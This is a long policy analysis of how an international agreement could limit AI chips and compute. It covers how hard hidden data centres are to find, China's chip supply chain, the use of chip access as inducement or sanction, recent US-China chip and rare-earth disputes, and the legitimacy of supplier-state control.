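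An agreement might also slow the trend. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running huge numbers of experiments on large clusters, and a cap on training would limit these experiments. The draft's restrictions on research aim to stop this kind of decay directly. Scher and colleagues think these restrictions are practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such work. But algorithmic ideas are much harder to contain than lithography machines.

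### Hidden data centres fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten define the breaking point of each part of an enforcement scheme as the size of violation at which it stops working. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored data centres honest, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared chips. Finding undeclared chips stops working first, at around 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Smaller data centres are harder to find, mostly because of their cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers that are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Electricity records don't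 help much, since there are probably more than 10,000 data centres above a tenth of a megawatt and millions of other businesses with similar demand.

They admit the 10,000 figure rests on this single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes nobody is trying to hide. They can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Better algorithms shrink the sites that inspectors have to find. A training run that takes 10,000 H100s three months today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four, so the site would shrink from a building with cooling towers to little more than a container. Under the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP, the search is already close to hopeless, because 390 H100s can break the limit in a month. Under the 10^27 limit in *A Narrow Path*, 10,000 H100s would need about three years, so the search still has some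 value. If the limit were lowered over time to keep ruling out the same model capabilities, however, four years of progress would cut the time needed to break it to two weeks.

Tracking new chips from the factory should keep working for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this because the supply chain is "unlikely to disperse in the coming years".

Koopmanschap and Barten's claim holds up well as a statement about market share, but less well as a basis for enforcement. Packaging work is spreading from TSMC to ASE, Amkor and Intel, but nearly all the world's AI computing power will still come from plants in a few friendly countries through 2028. However, China already has a separate supply chain with several fabs, its own memory maker and its own packaging firms. The scheme's last resort if tracking fails is to halt production, which governments outside China can't order there. Koopmanschap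 and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is now the difficult part.

They also think that secret fabs can't make leading AI chips today because of the size and complexity required. The complexity argument is stronger than the size argument. At Epoch AI's illustrative yield, a wafer gives about 25 Ascend 950s, or 12 H100-equivalents, so secretly making 10,000 H100-equivalents a year would take only about 800 wafers, which SMIC's advanced lines could start in half a day. But even a small secret fab would need nearly every kind of machine that a large one needs, and most of those come from a handful of foreign suppliers. Monitors should therefore track etching, deposition and inspection tools as well as lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as violations come to need less computing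 power.

### What wears out first

| Measure | What weakens it | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for hidden chips | Better algorithms, growing stocks | Already weak below 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Refusing China finished AI chips | Huawei's output, smuggling | Partly gone |
| Refusing China DUV machines | Several hundred already there | Mostly gone, except for servicing |
| Refusing China HBM | Growing Chinese production | Until about 2028 to 2030 |
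| Refusing China EUV machines | China's own EUV programme | Beyond 2030 |
| Counting chips made outside China | More packaging firms | Beyond 2030, with more plants to watch |

The dates are rough, and those for HBM and EUV depend on Chinese programmes that outsiders know about mostly from leaks and company announcements. An allied regime without China would depend mainly on the four refusals in the table and would weaken as each one lapsed. Its members would meanwhile learn less about Chinese production.

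If an agreement included China's plants, rival supply would matter much less for counting chips. Chips from SMIC would go into the register like chips from TSMC, and inspectors would also visit new Chinese fabs. Governments could also halt production everywhere as a last resort. The threat of cutting off supplies to a party that cheats would still weaken as China needed foreign suppliers less, so the agreement would have to offer its members other incentives.

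Inspectors in China would have to start counting chips well before they reach the packaging plant. If Huawei produces 1.5 million Ascends a year and each takes eight months to make, about a million are in production at any time, compared with fewer than 400,000 if each took three months. Inspectors who counted only finished chips on the first day would miss all the chips still in production.

Lithography machines made in China would also have to go on the register, and monitors would have no foreign supplier's list to check them against. Registering them would be easiest early on. With five machines a year, monitors could follow each one from the factory to its fab. If monitoring began after China had made a few hundred, monitors would have to trust Aishengna's own records for the ones they never saw.

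Including China's plants would not slow improvements in algorithms, and it would limit the accumulation of computing power only from the day counting began. At the present rate, the world would gain more AI computing power during a year of negotiations than had been sold in total by the end of 2025.

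## Can access to chips persuade states to join an agreement and keep it?

Governments will enter those negotiations only if they expect to gain from the result, and supplier states have something that most of the others want. They could use it as an inducement, giving parties the AI chips, chipmaking equipment or cloud computing that they refuse to everyone else, as the MIRI draft's rules on non-parties would do. They could also use it as a sanction and stop supply after a violation. Roughly, a state gains from joining and then from complying when:

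value of supply × chance that it continues + other benefits > cost of inspections and limits

chance of being caught × loss from a cut-off > gain from cheating

An agreement's other benefits include limits on rivals. These would probably matter more to the United States and China than any supply of chips, but access to chips could be the main attraction for a smaller state.

| What suppliers offer | What happens after a cut-off | What the buyer risks by relying on it |
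|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Access ends the same day | Everything it runs there |
| Finished chips | Existing chips work for years | Falling behind as others buy newer ones |
| Chipmaking equipment | Existing lines run until parts and service run out | Least, since it can make its own chips |

Buyers will tend to prefer the offers near the bottom of the table because a supplier can't easily take them back. For the same reason, those offers give suppliers the weakest sanction.

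### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the usual model. States without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return they received pledges of help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now, and about 190 states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Access to peaceful nuclear technology explains only part of this, because many members lived under American protection and most of the rest had little use for a bomb. South Korea is the best example of supply working as leverage. In the mid-1970s it planned to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium, but dropped the plan after the United States and Canada put its reactor purchases at risk.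 However, South Korea also depended on the United States for its defence, and China does not.

Suppliers sometimes undermined the bargain. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the supplier states agreed to sell India reactors and fuel anyway, which gave it much of what members were promised.

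Some buyers also had reason to doubt the suppliers. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two power reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil if it froze its plutonium production. Construction fell years behind, Washington accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme, and the deal collapsed in 2002 with neither reactor finished. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

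Offering access in exchange for compliance works less well with chips than with reactors. Ordinary reactor fuel isn't enriched enough for a bomb, and because a reactor needs new fuel every year or two, its supplier keeps some leverage for decades. A hospital's H100s could be used to train a forbidden model without modification, and they keep running without further supplies from Nvidia.

### Why a buyer might wait

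Suppliers' leverage is shrinking as China's own chip production grows, so a buyer may get better terms by holding out.

Suppose a state wants 100 units of computing power a year. Its own plants make 20 units in year 1 and 15 more each year until they level off at 80 in year 5. Without foreign supply, it would be 80 units short in year 1 and 20 short from year 5 onwards. Suppose also that suppliers can demand inspections and limits whose burden on the buyer equals half of its shortage in the year it signs, and that these terms then stay fixed until year 10.

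| When the buyer signs | Shortages before signing | Cost of the terms afterwards | Total cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 10 years × 40 = 400 | 400 |
| Year 3 | 145 | 8 years × 25 = 200 | 345 |
| Year 5 | 230 | 6 years × 10 = 60 | 290 |
| Never | 350 | 0 | 350 |

Signing at once is the buyer's worst choice, worse even than never signing. The buyer does best by accepting a chip shortage for four years and then joining on light terms. To get a signature in year 1, the suppliers would have to reduce what they demand of the buyer from 40 units a year to 29, the level at which signing at once is as good as waiting.

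Doubt about future supply further reduces what a state will give up to join. A state with plenty of foreign chips has less reason to buy from its own plants. Suppose signing early keeps those plants at 20 units. If the suppliers cut the state off after five years, it has to expand from that level and falls short by 250 units over the next five years. A buyer that sees a one-in-three chance of this would give up only about 25 units a year under an agreement. A buyer that waited has much less to fear from a cut-off because its plants already make 80 units.

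The example treats a chip today as worth the same as a chip in ten years. A government that expected the next two years to decide who leads in AI would value early supply far more than later supply and might sign quickly. It would also be the least willing to accept limits on how it used the chips.

To ease doubts about supply, the IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members that meet their inspection duties but can't buy fuel elsewhere. A similar reserve of chips would be out of date within a few years. If it were large enough to reassure honest buyers, it would also make a cutoff less harmful to a buyer that cheated.

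### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

The United States has been offering and withdrawing chips in its dealings with China since 2025, though for money and trade concessions rather than limits on AI. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had slowed down to comply with earlier rules, and in July it reversed that decision. Chinese officials then summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

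In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy the much faster H200. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). This time Beijing held up the imports. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026), although Washington had by then licensed a wider group of buyers (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

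Beijing relented a little that month. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and that total purchases might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of training capacity for a while and was still aiming for self-sufficiency.

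The first Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US government had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that those chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

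Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in mid-November. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts that the company's forecasts no longer included such sales. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, so 80,000 of them equal about 9 per cent of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei this year.

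In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed weak demand, describing "a paucity of orders" as China tries to build its own chips, and said China was probably many years behind. But Chinese companies did want H200s, or Beijing wouldn't have needed to ration them. The government seems to have valued them less than its companies did, because every order for Nvidia was one that Huawei didn't get. This resembles the strategy of the buyer in the example, which accepts a shortage now to depend less on foreigners later.

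The H200 was also only Nvidia's second-tier chip. Washington has never offered China the newest processors or EUV machines, and Beijing might respond differently if it did. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to a generous offer, but it suggests that an agreement can't rely on older chips as its main attraction.

American policy gave China little reason to trust a promise of supply. Sales of the H20 chip to China went from legal to blocked to legal again in about three months. On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released new limits on Chinese companies' use of AI chips in data centres abroad. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Trump often takes or threatens such action before these meetings. When a government tightens and loosens its controls to suit trade talks, a foreign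 buyer can't tell whether good behaviour on AI would protect its supply of chips.

### Cutting off a state that already has chips

A cut-off stops new supply, but a state keeps the chips it already has. Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up a third of China's stock implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of those chips, run together, would exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in under two hours and the much higher limit in *A Narrow Path* in about two months. A cut-off would not have had much effect by then.

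A state cut off from foreign chips would feel the loss later, as the world's stock grew. Suppose that stock doubled each year from 20 million chips, while a state that began with 2 million could add only a million a year from its own plants. Its share would fall from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent in three years. That would be a severe penalty for a government that expected AI competition to last for decades, but it would hardly deter one that thought a single forbidden training run would win outright. Scher and colleagues fear the second kind of violator most.

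Threatening to cut off supply may still work better than the number of sanctioned countries suggests. A government that fears losing its supply gives in before suppliers impose the penalty, as South Korea did, so suppliers end up punishing mostly states that cared too little about losing it.

The agreement could strengthen the threat of a cut-off by capping production to keep stocks small, or by keeping a state's chips in data centres abroad, where the host could switch them off. Chips that stop working without a renewed licence would have the same effect at home. Each measure would also make the state more dependent and so less willing to sign.

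The United States would be even harder to deter. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, the countries that could cut off new ones, depend on American protection. Chinese negotiators would want another way to punish an American violation, which China already has.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for magnets, lasers and some chipmaking materials. China mined 61 per cent and refined 91 per cent of the world's key rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by S&P Global (2026).

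China restricted exports of several rare earths in April 2025, in retaliation for Trump's tariffs. In October it greatly widened the controls and required case-by-case approval of exports for advanced chipmaking. This came less than two weeks after the United States had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In November the two governments paused both expansions for a year. China's restrictions are the clearest case so far of one side using a chokepoint to make the other pause a control.

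The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) described a Chinese commitment to effectively eliminate its controls on rare earths. But BusinessWorld's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) reported in May that exports of some, including yttrium and scandium, which chipmakers use, were still tightly restricted. In November, Beijing extended the pause on the October rules by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). This keeps the threat of those rules much closer than a one-year extension would. China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is also on hold until 27 January, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

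In a treaty, this counter-leverage could make suppliers' promises more credible, because they would hesitate to cut off a complying country that could retaliate. But a country that had cheated could use the same threat to escape punishment. China's leverage will also weaken as other countries build refineries, which gives Beijing a reason to use it soon.

### What the two governments have agreed

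The American and Chinese governments are holding official talks on AI, but these do not yet cover chip production. Their officials discussed AI in September as part of trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

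*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. Their AI clauses provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another exchange by November, and the incident channel, but do not mention chips, factories or limits of any kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

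Trump has sent mixed signals about cooperating with China on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described him rejecting guardrails in public while his officials discussed them with China. A week after the summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

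When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had also discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI.

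China's published account is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention guardrails or chips, or report a session of the dialogue that was due that month.

Chips came up around the summit only as a source of dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the issues the leaders left unresolved. The November 2025 trade deal mentions chip companies, but it commits China to stop retaliating against American ones, which is unrelated to counting the chips they make.

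These texts fall short of even the first step in Scher and colleagues' timetable, in which each country tracks chips independently and exchanges limited declarations. The incident channel could still help prepare for that step, because officials who have used it would know whom to call about a missing shipment. Xi and Trump also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for US-China relations, and they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The tariff truce, which runs out in January, is likely to take up most of that meeting.

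## By what right would a few supplier states control access to AI compute?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI chips, about 190 other governments would have to live under rules those two had written. If the United States and its allies wrote the rules instead, China would be left out as well.

A state normally needs nobody's permission to refuse a sale, and the buyer goes elsewhere. Buyers of AI chips have almost nowhere else to go, so a joint refusal by the supplier states works much like a law for everyone else. Akimitsu traces this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who described in 1945 how a large state can turn smaller partners' dependence on its trade into political power.

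### The case for supplier control

An AI disaster might spread beyond the country where it started. If a company in California or Shenzhen built a system that helped someone release an engineered virus, people would die in countries that had no say in building it. A government that allows such systems to be built imposes a risk on foreigners without asking them, so leaving access to compute uncontrolled is no more democratic than letting a few supplier states control it.

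Waiting for everyone to agree could also take too long. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, and it took over four more years to come into force. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a training limit proposed at the start of ten years of talks would have to be about 59,000 times lower (3^10) by the end to prevent the same capability.

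The governments with power over ASML, TSMC and the HBM makers also have a special duty to slow a dangerous build-up of AI compute, because they are among the few that can. In the same way, a swimmer standing beside a drowning child has a duty that people further away don't have.

The analogy of a swimmer rescuing a drowning child supports less than it seems to. The swimmer has a duty to help but gains no right to charge for the rescue or run the child's life afterwards. The analogy also assumes that everyone can see the child drowning, whereas a government that doubts the danger from AI will see only a refusal to sell.

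### The case against

Countries with few chips have contributed least to the danger, and a production cap could hold them near their present share of the world's chips. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and allows 2 million more a year. A country with 20,000 has 0.1 per cent of the total. To reach 1 per cent in five years, it would need 300,000, so it would have to buy 2.8 per cent of all the new chips, 28 times its present share. Few such countries would manage this unless the cap reserved chips for them.

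Suppliers could also use safety as cover for commercial or military advantage. In a talk published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the chip partnership Pax Silica, said the United States must win the AI race, partly by making American-led systems "the global default". His remarks don't prove that any particular refusal to sell is commercial, but a refused buyer has no way to tell whether it is.

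One useful test is whether a rule limits the states that wrote it. The MIRI draft passes because its training ban would apply to all developers, including American and Chinese ones. American export controls fail because they don't limit what American companies may train at home.

### Consent and results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, which rules have when the people who live under them helped make them, from "output" legitimacy, which rules have when they solve the problem. Supplier control has little input legitimacy and has to rely on output legitimacy. Its defenders therefore need to show that it reduces the danger and that a less exclusive arrangement wouldn't do as well.

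In 2006, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for international bodies. It requires the continuing consent of democratic states, but not of every state, because many governments don't represent their people. A body must also respect basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would bring, act in line with its stated aims, and give outsiders enough information to challenge its decisions. Buchanan and Keohane weren't writing about export controls, but their standard is easy to apply to them. A chip regime could meet it without China's agreement, but would need the agreement of democracies that mostly buy chips, such as India and Brazil, and would have to explain its refusals to supply chips.

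CSIS raises the same concern about American chip controls. It wants the US standards agency, NIST, to review any chip-level requirement in an open process with industry and allies, which it thinks would make the controls more legitimate. This would probably improve the rules, but the US government would still decide them. As an example of buyers losing trust, CSIS cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet partly because they worry about American control through its software.

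### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country could buy chips totaling up to 790 million points on the US government's performance scale from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 points each.

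India and Luxembourg had the same cap, which allowed one H100 for about every 29,000 Indians and one for every 14 Luxembourgers. The European Commission objected that the tiers also split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, and approved companies had separate allowances.

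The rule's results made it hard to defend as a safety measure. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 50,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and reach 10^27 in less than eight months, and companies in the top tier faced no limit on training. The caps did more to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, and to make smuggling to China harder, than to improve safety.

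The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before the caps were due to apply. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Washington instead negotiated with buyers one at a time, starting with the Gulf states. Buyers escaped the caps, but governments could no longer read the rule to see where they stood.

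### Pax Silica

The State Department launched the Pax Silica alliance in December 2025 to reduce its partners' reliance on China for minerals, chips and other AI supplies. Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* lists the first signatories as Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Signing is not binding. By June 2026 the alliance had 24 members, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), and 35 countries had endorsed a related statement on AI.

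In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise to try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, and to cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology. The text does not define a trusted partner or include a voting rule, a test for admission or a way to appeal. The December 2025 wording, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, includes a tribute to President Trump's call for American leadership, but the copy on the Lithuanian government's website does not.

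At first the State Department told partners that the initiative was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. When India joined in February 2026, Helberg condemned the "economic coercion and blackmail" that America's friends faced, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. In August Reuters saw a draft American letter to the 35 countries, stating that joining China's rival framework would probably mean exclusion from the American one and that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson replied that each country has the right to choose its partners.

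Beijing complained about "exclusive groupings" in September, when reporters asked about an American pilot project in Panama. According to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026), the project would verify the origin, custody and compliance of cargo for AI infrastructure, semiconductors and critical minerals. A chip treaty would need a similar chain-of-custody record. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) puts the project's cost at $50 million and raises questions about who would pay for it and monitor it.

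China's objection has some merit, because whoever runs such a record can use it to block a rival's cargo. But China decides its own rare earth licences alone, and it is building its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which grew from 29 members to 38, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). A cargo record run jointly by both camps would answer the objection better than either grouping does.

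On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further text in San Francisco. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed on five working groups and on shared definitions of sensitive technology, but took on no treaty obligations. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, did not sign.

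### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan American bill introduced in April 2026, would give allied suppliers such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners".

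A state that withholds its own goods can appeal to its own sovereignty. The MATCH Act goes further, because the United States would decide what a Dutch company may do in China with Dutch machines. The Netherlands could pass matching rules within the 150 days, and these would formally be Dutch law, but its consent would count for less because it was given under a deadline and a threat.

The Dutch government says it prefers case-by-case licences and voluntary cooperation. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government worries the bill would weaken trust in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-member group that coordinates export controls on goods with military uses. The cost would fall mostly on ASML, whose finance chief estimated that a full ban on servicing in China would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, or about €4.7 billion on 2025 sales. ASML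 could also face legal trouble in China for obeying the American rules.

Supporters of these controls can point to an IO+ report that yields at Chinese fabs would decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. A ban on new sales would have much less effect, because China's two big memory makers have already stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. Opponents reply that banning either maintenance or sales would push China to build its own tools faster. Some critics also find it odd to restrict Dutch machines while Washington licenses Nvidia chips for China.

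Congress has partly met these objections. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence bill. The new version would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of banning the work outright. A companion bill would stop Nvidia from selling China its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, for at least 18 months, so the American company would share the cost. Congress has not yet voted on the combined text.

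An AI agreement would need ASML's records and the Dutch government's help in checking them. Washington may get both for a while by applying pressure, but a government that feels coerced has little reason to volunteer information or help.

### What buyers said about the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Nuclear exporters formed a similar group after India's 1974 nuclear test. Seven supplier states began meeting privately in London, and in 1978 the group published common rules on what to sell and under what conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, decides by consensus and has no treaty of its own.

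Developing countries argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had added conditions the treaty doesn't contain. They also objected to its secrecy and favouritism, which its 2008 exemption for India seemed to confirm. India has since tried to join the group, and China has held up its application, arguing that members should belong to the treaty. So one member can block a decision for reasons that others suspect are political.

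The Nuclear Suppliers Group answered some of these complaints. It held open seminars in the late 1990s and adopted criteria for selling the most sensitive technology in 2011, but it has never given buyers a vote. Its rules have lasted partly because they support the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state chose to join. A group of chip suppliers would have no such treaty to support, so the same complaints would be harder to answer.

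| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | What the rules demand of their authors | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | US Commerce Department | No cap on American buyers | Seek a bilateral deal |
| Pax Silica | United States, with members' agreement | Nothing binding | Ask to join |
| MATCH Act | US Congress | Controls on American toolmakers too | Comply or lobby within 150 days |
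| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 members, by consensus | Conditions on their own exports | Attend briefings |
| MIRI draft | United States and China | The same training ban and monitoring | Join, and speak without a vote |

### Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea

Taiwan has had no seat at the United Nations since 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's place to Beijing. It does not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement, although it models its own export control list on theirs. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan has been invited to join Pax Silica and takes part in its summits, but has not signed.

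Some international bodies have admitted Taiwan without settling whether it is a state. It joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", with a vote and the right to bring disputes, and it belongs to the Pacific tuna commission as a "fishing entity". A chip agreement could admit chip-making territories in the same way. Beijing accepted both formulas, but its tolerance can end. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016 and then stopped receiving invitations.

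Leaving Taiwan out of an agreement would be unjust as well as impractical. Many Taiwanese believe TSMC's importance to the world helps protect them from China, so a cap on its output, or a plan to move its work abroad, would affect their security. Nobody else can fairly make that decision for Taiwan's 23 million people. Inspectors also couldn't enter a TSMC fab in Taiwan without the government's permission, which gives Taipei bargaining power whatever its formal status.

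The Netherlands and South Korea can refuse to sign the MIRI draft, so if they joined, they would at least have consented to its text. But they would have no vote on the founding Executive Council when it later set a production cap or blocked a sale. A cap on HBM would affect South Korea more than either voting member.

Adding them makes agreement harder, because the Council decides by consensus. If each member independently favoured a proposal 90 per cent of the time, two members would agree on 81 per cent of proposals, but five members, including Japan, would agree on only 59 per cent. One compromise is to let a supplier vote only on measures that bind its own plants.

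### Remedies

An agreement could give buyer states seats on the body that controls access to chips. The IAEA's 35-member board reserves some places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects most of the rest by region. The fund that helps poorer countries phase out ozone-damaging chemicals goes further. Its committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and a contested vote needs a majority of each group. This arrangement would suit decisions on how to share out chips, but it would work badly for urgent ones, such as stopping a shipment to a state that has just expelled inspectors.

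Parties that complied could be guaranteed the right to buy a fixed share of each year's chip output. If annual output were capped at 2 million H100-equivalents and poorer members were entitled to a tenth of it, their share would cost about $6 billion at $30,000 a chip. Many couldn't afford the chips or the electricity to run them. Giving them time on computers in monitored data centres would be cheaper and safer, but the host could cut off their access.

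Suppliers could publish the conditions a buyer has to meet, such as registering its chips, admitting inspectors and prosecuting smugglers, and then sell to any country that meets them. CSIS suggests a voluntary version in which firms get faster approval if they let others verify how they use their chips. Published conditions would also help buyers judge the suppliers' motives. If China met every condition and Washington still refused to sell, other buyers would know that safety was not the reason.

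In December 2022 China challenged American chip controls at the WTO, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security issues. An agreement would therefore need its own appeals panel, with members from buyer states. Refusals should stand while the panel considers them, because a wrongly refused buyer loses a few months, whereas chips sold by mistake are hard to recover.

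The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. When its members met in 1995 to decide whether to extend it, the states without nuclear weapons used the deadline to win new pledges, including one to make export controls more transparent. They also agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, which gave up that leverage. An expiry date in a chip agreement could encourage buyers to wait for easier terms, and if renewal required consensus, a single holdout could end the regime. Renewal by a two-thirds vote, including a majority of suppliers and a majority of buyers, would reduce the risk from a holdout.

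Suppliers could publish criteria and accept appeals immediately without giving up much power, so they have the least excuse for omitting those two measures. They will resist seats and expiry dates much more strongly. None of the five measures would help much in a regime meant to deny chips to China, because no fair criterion could guarantee that result.
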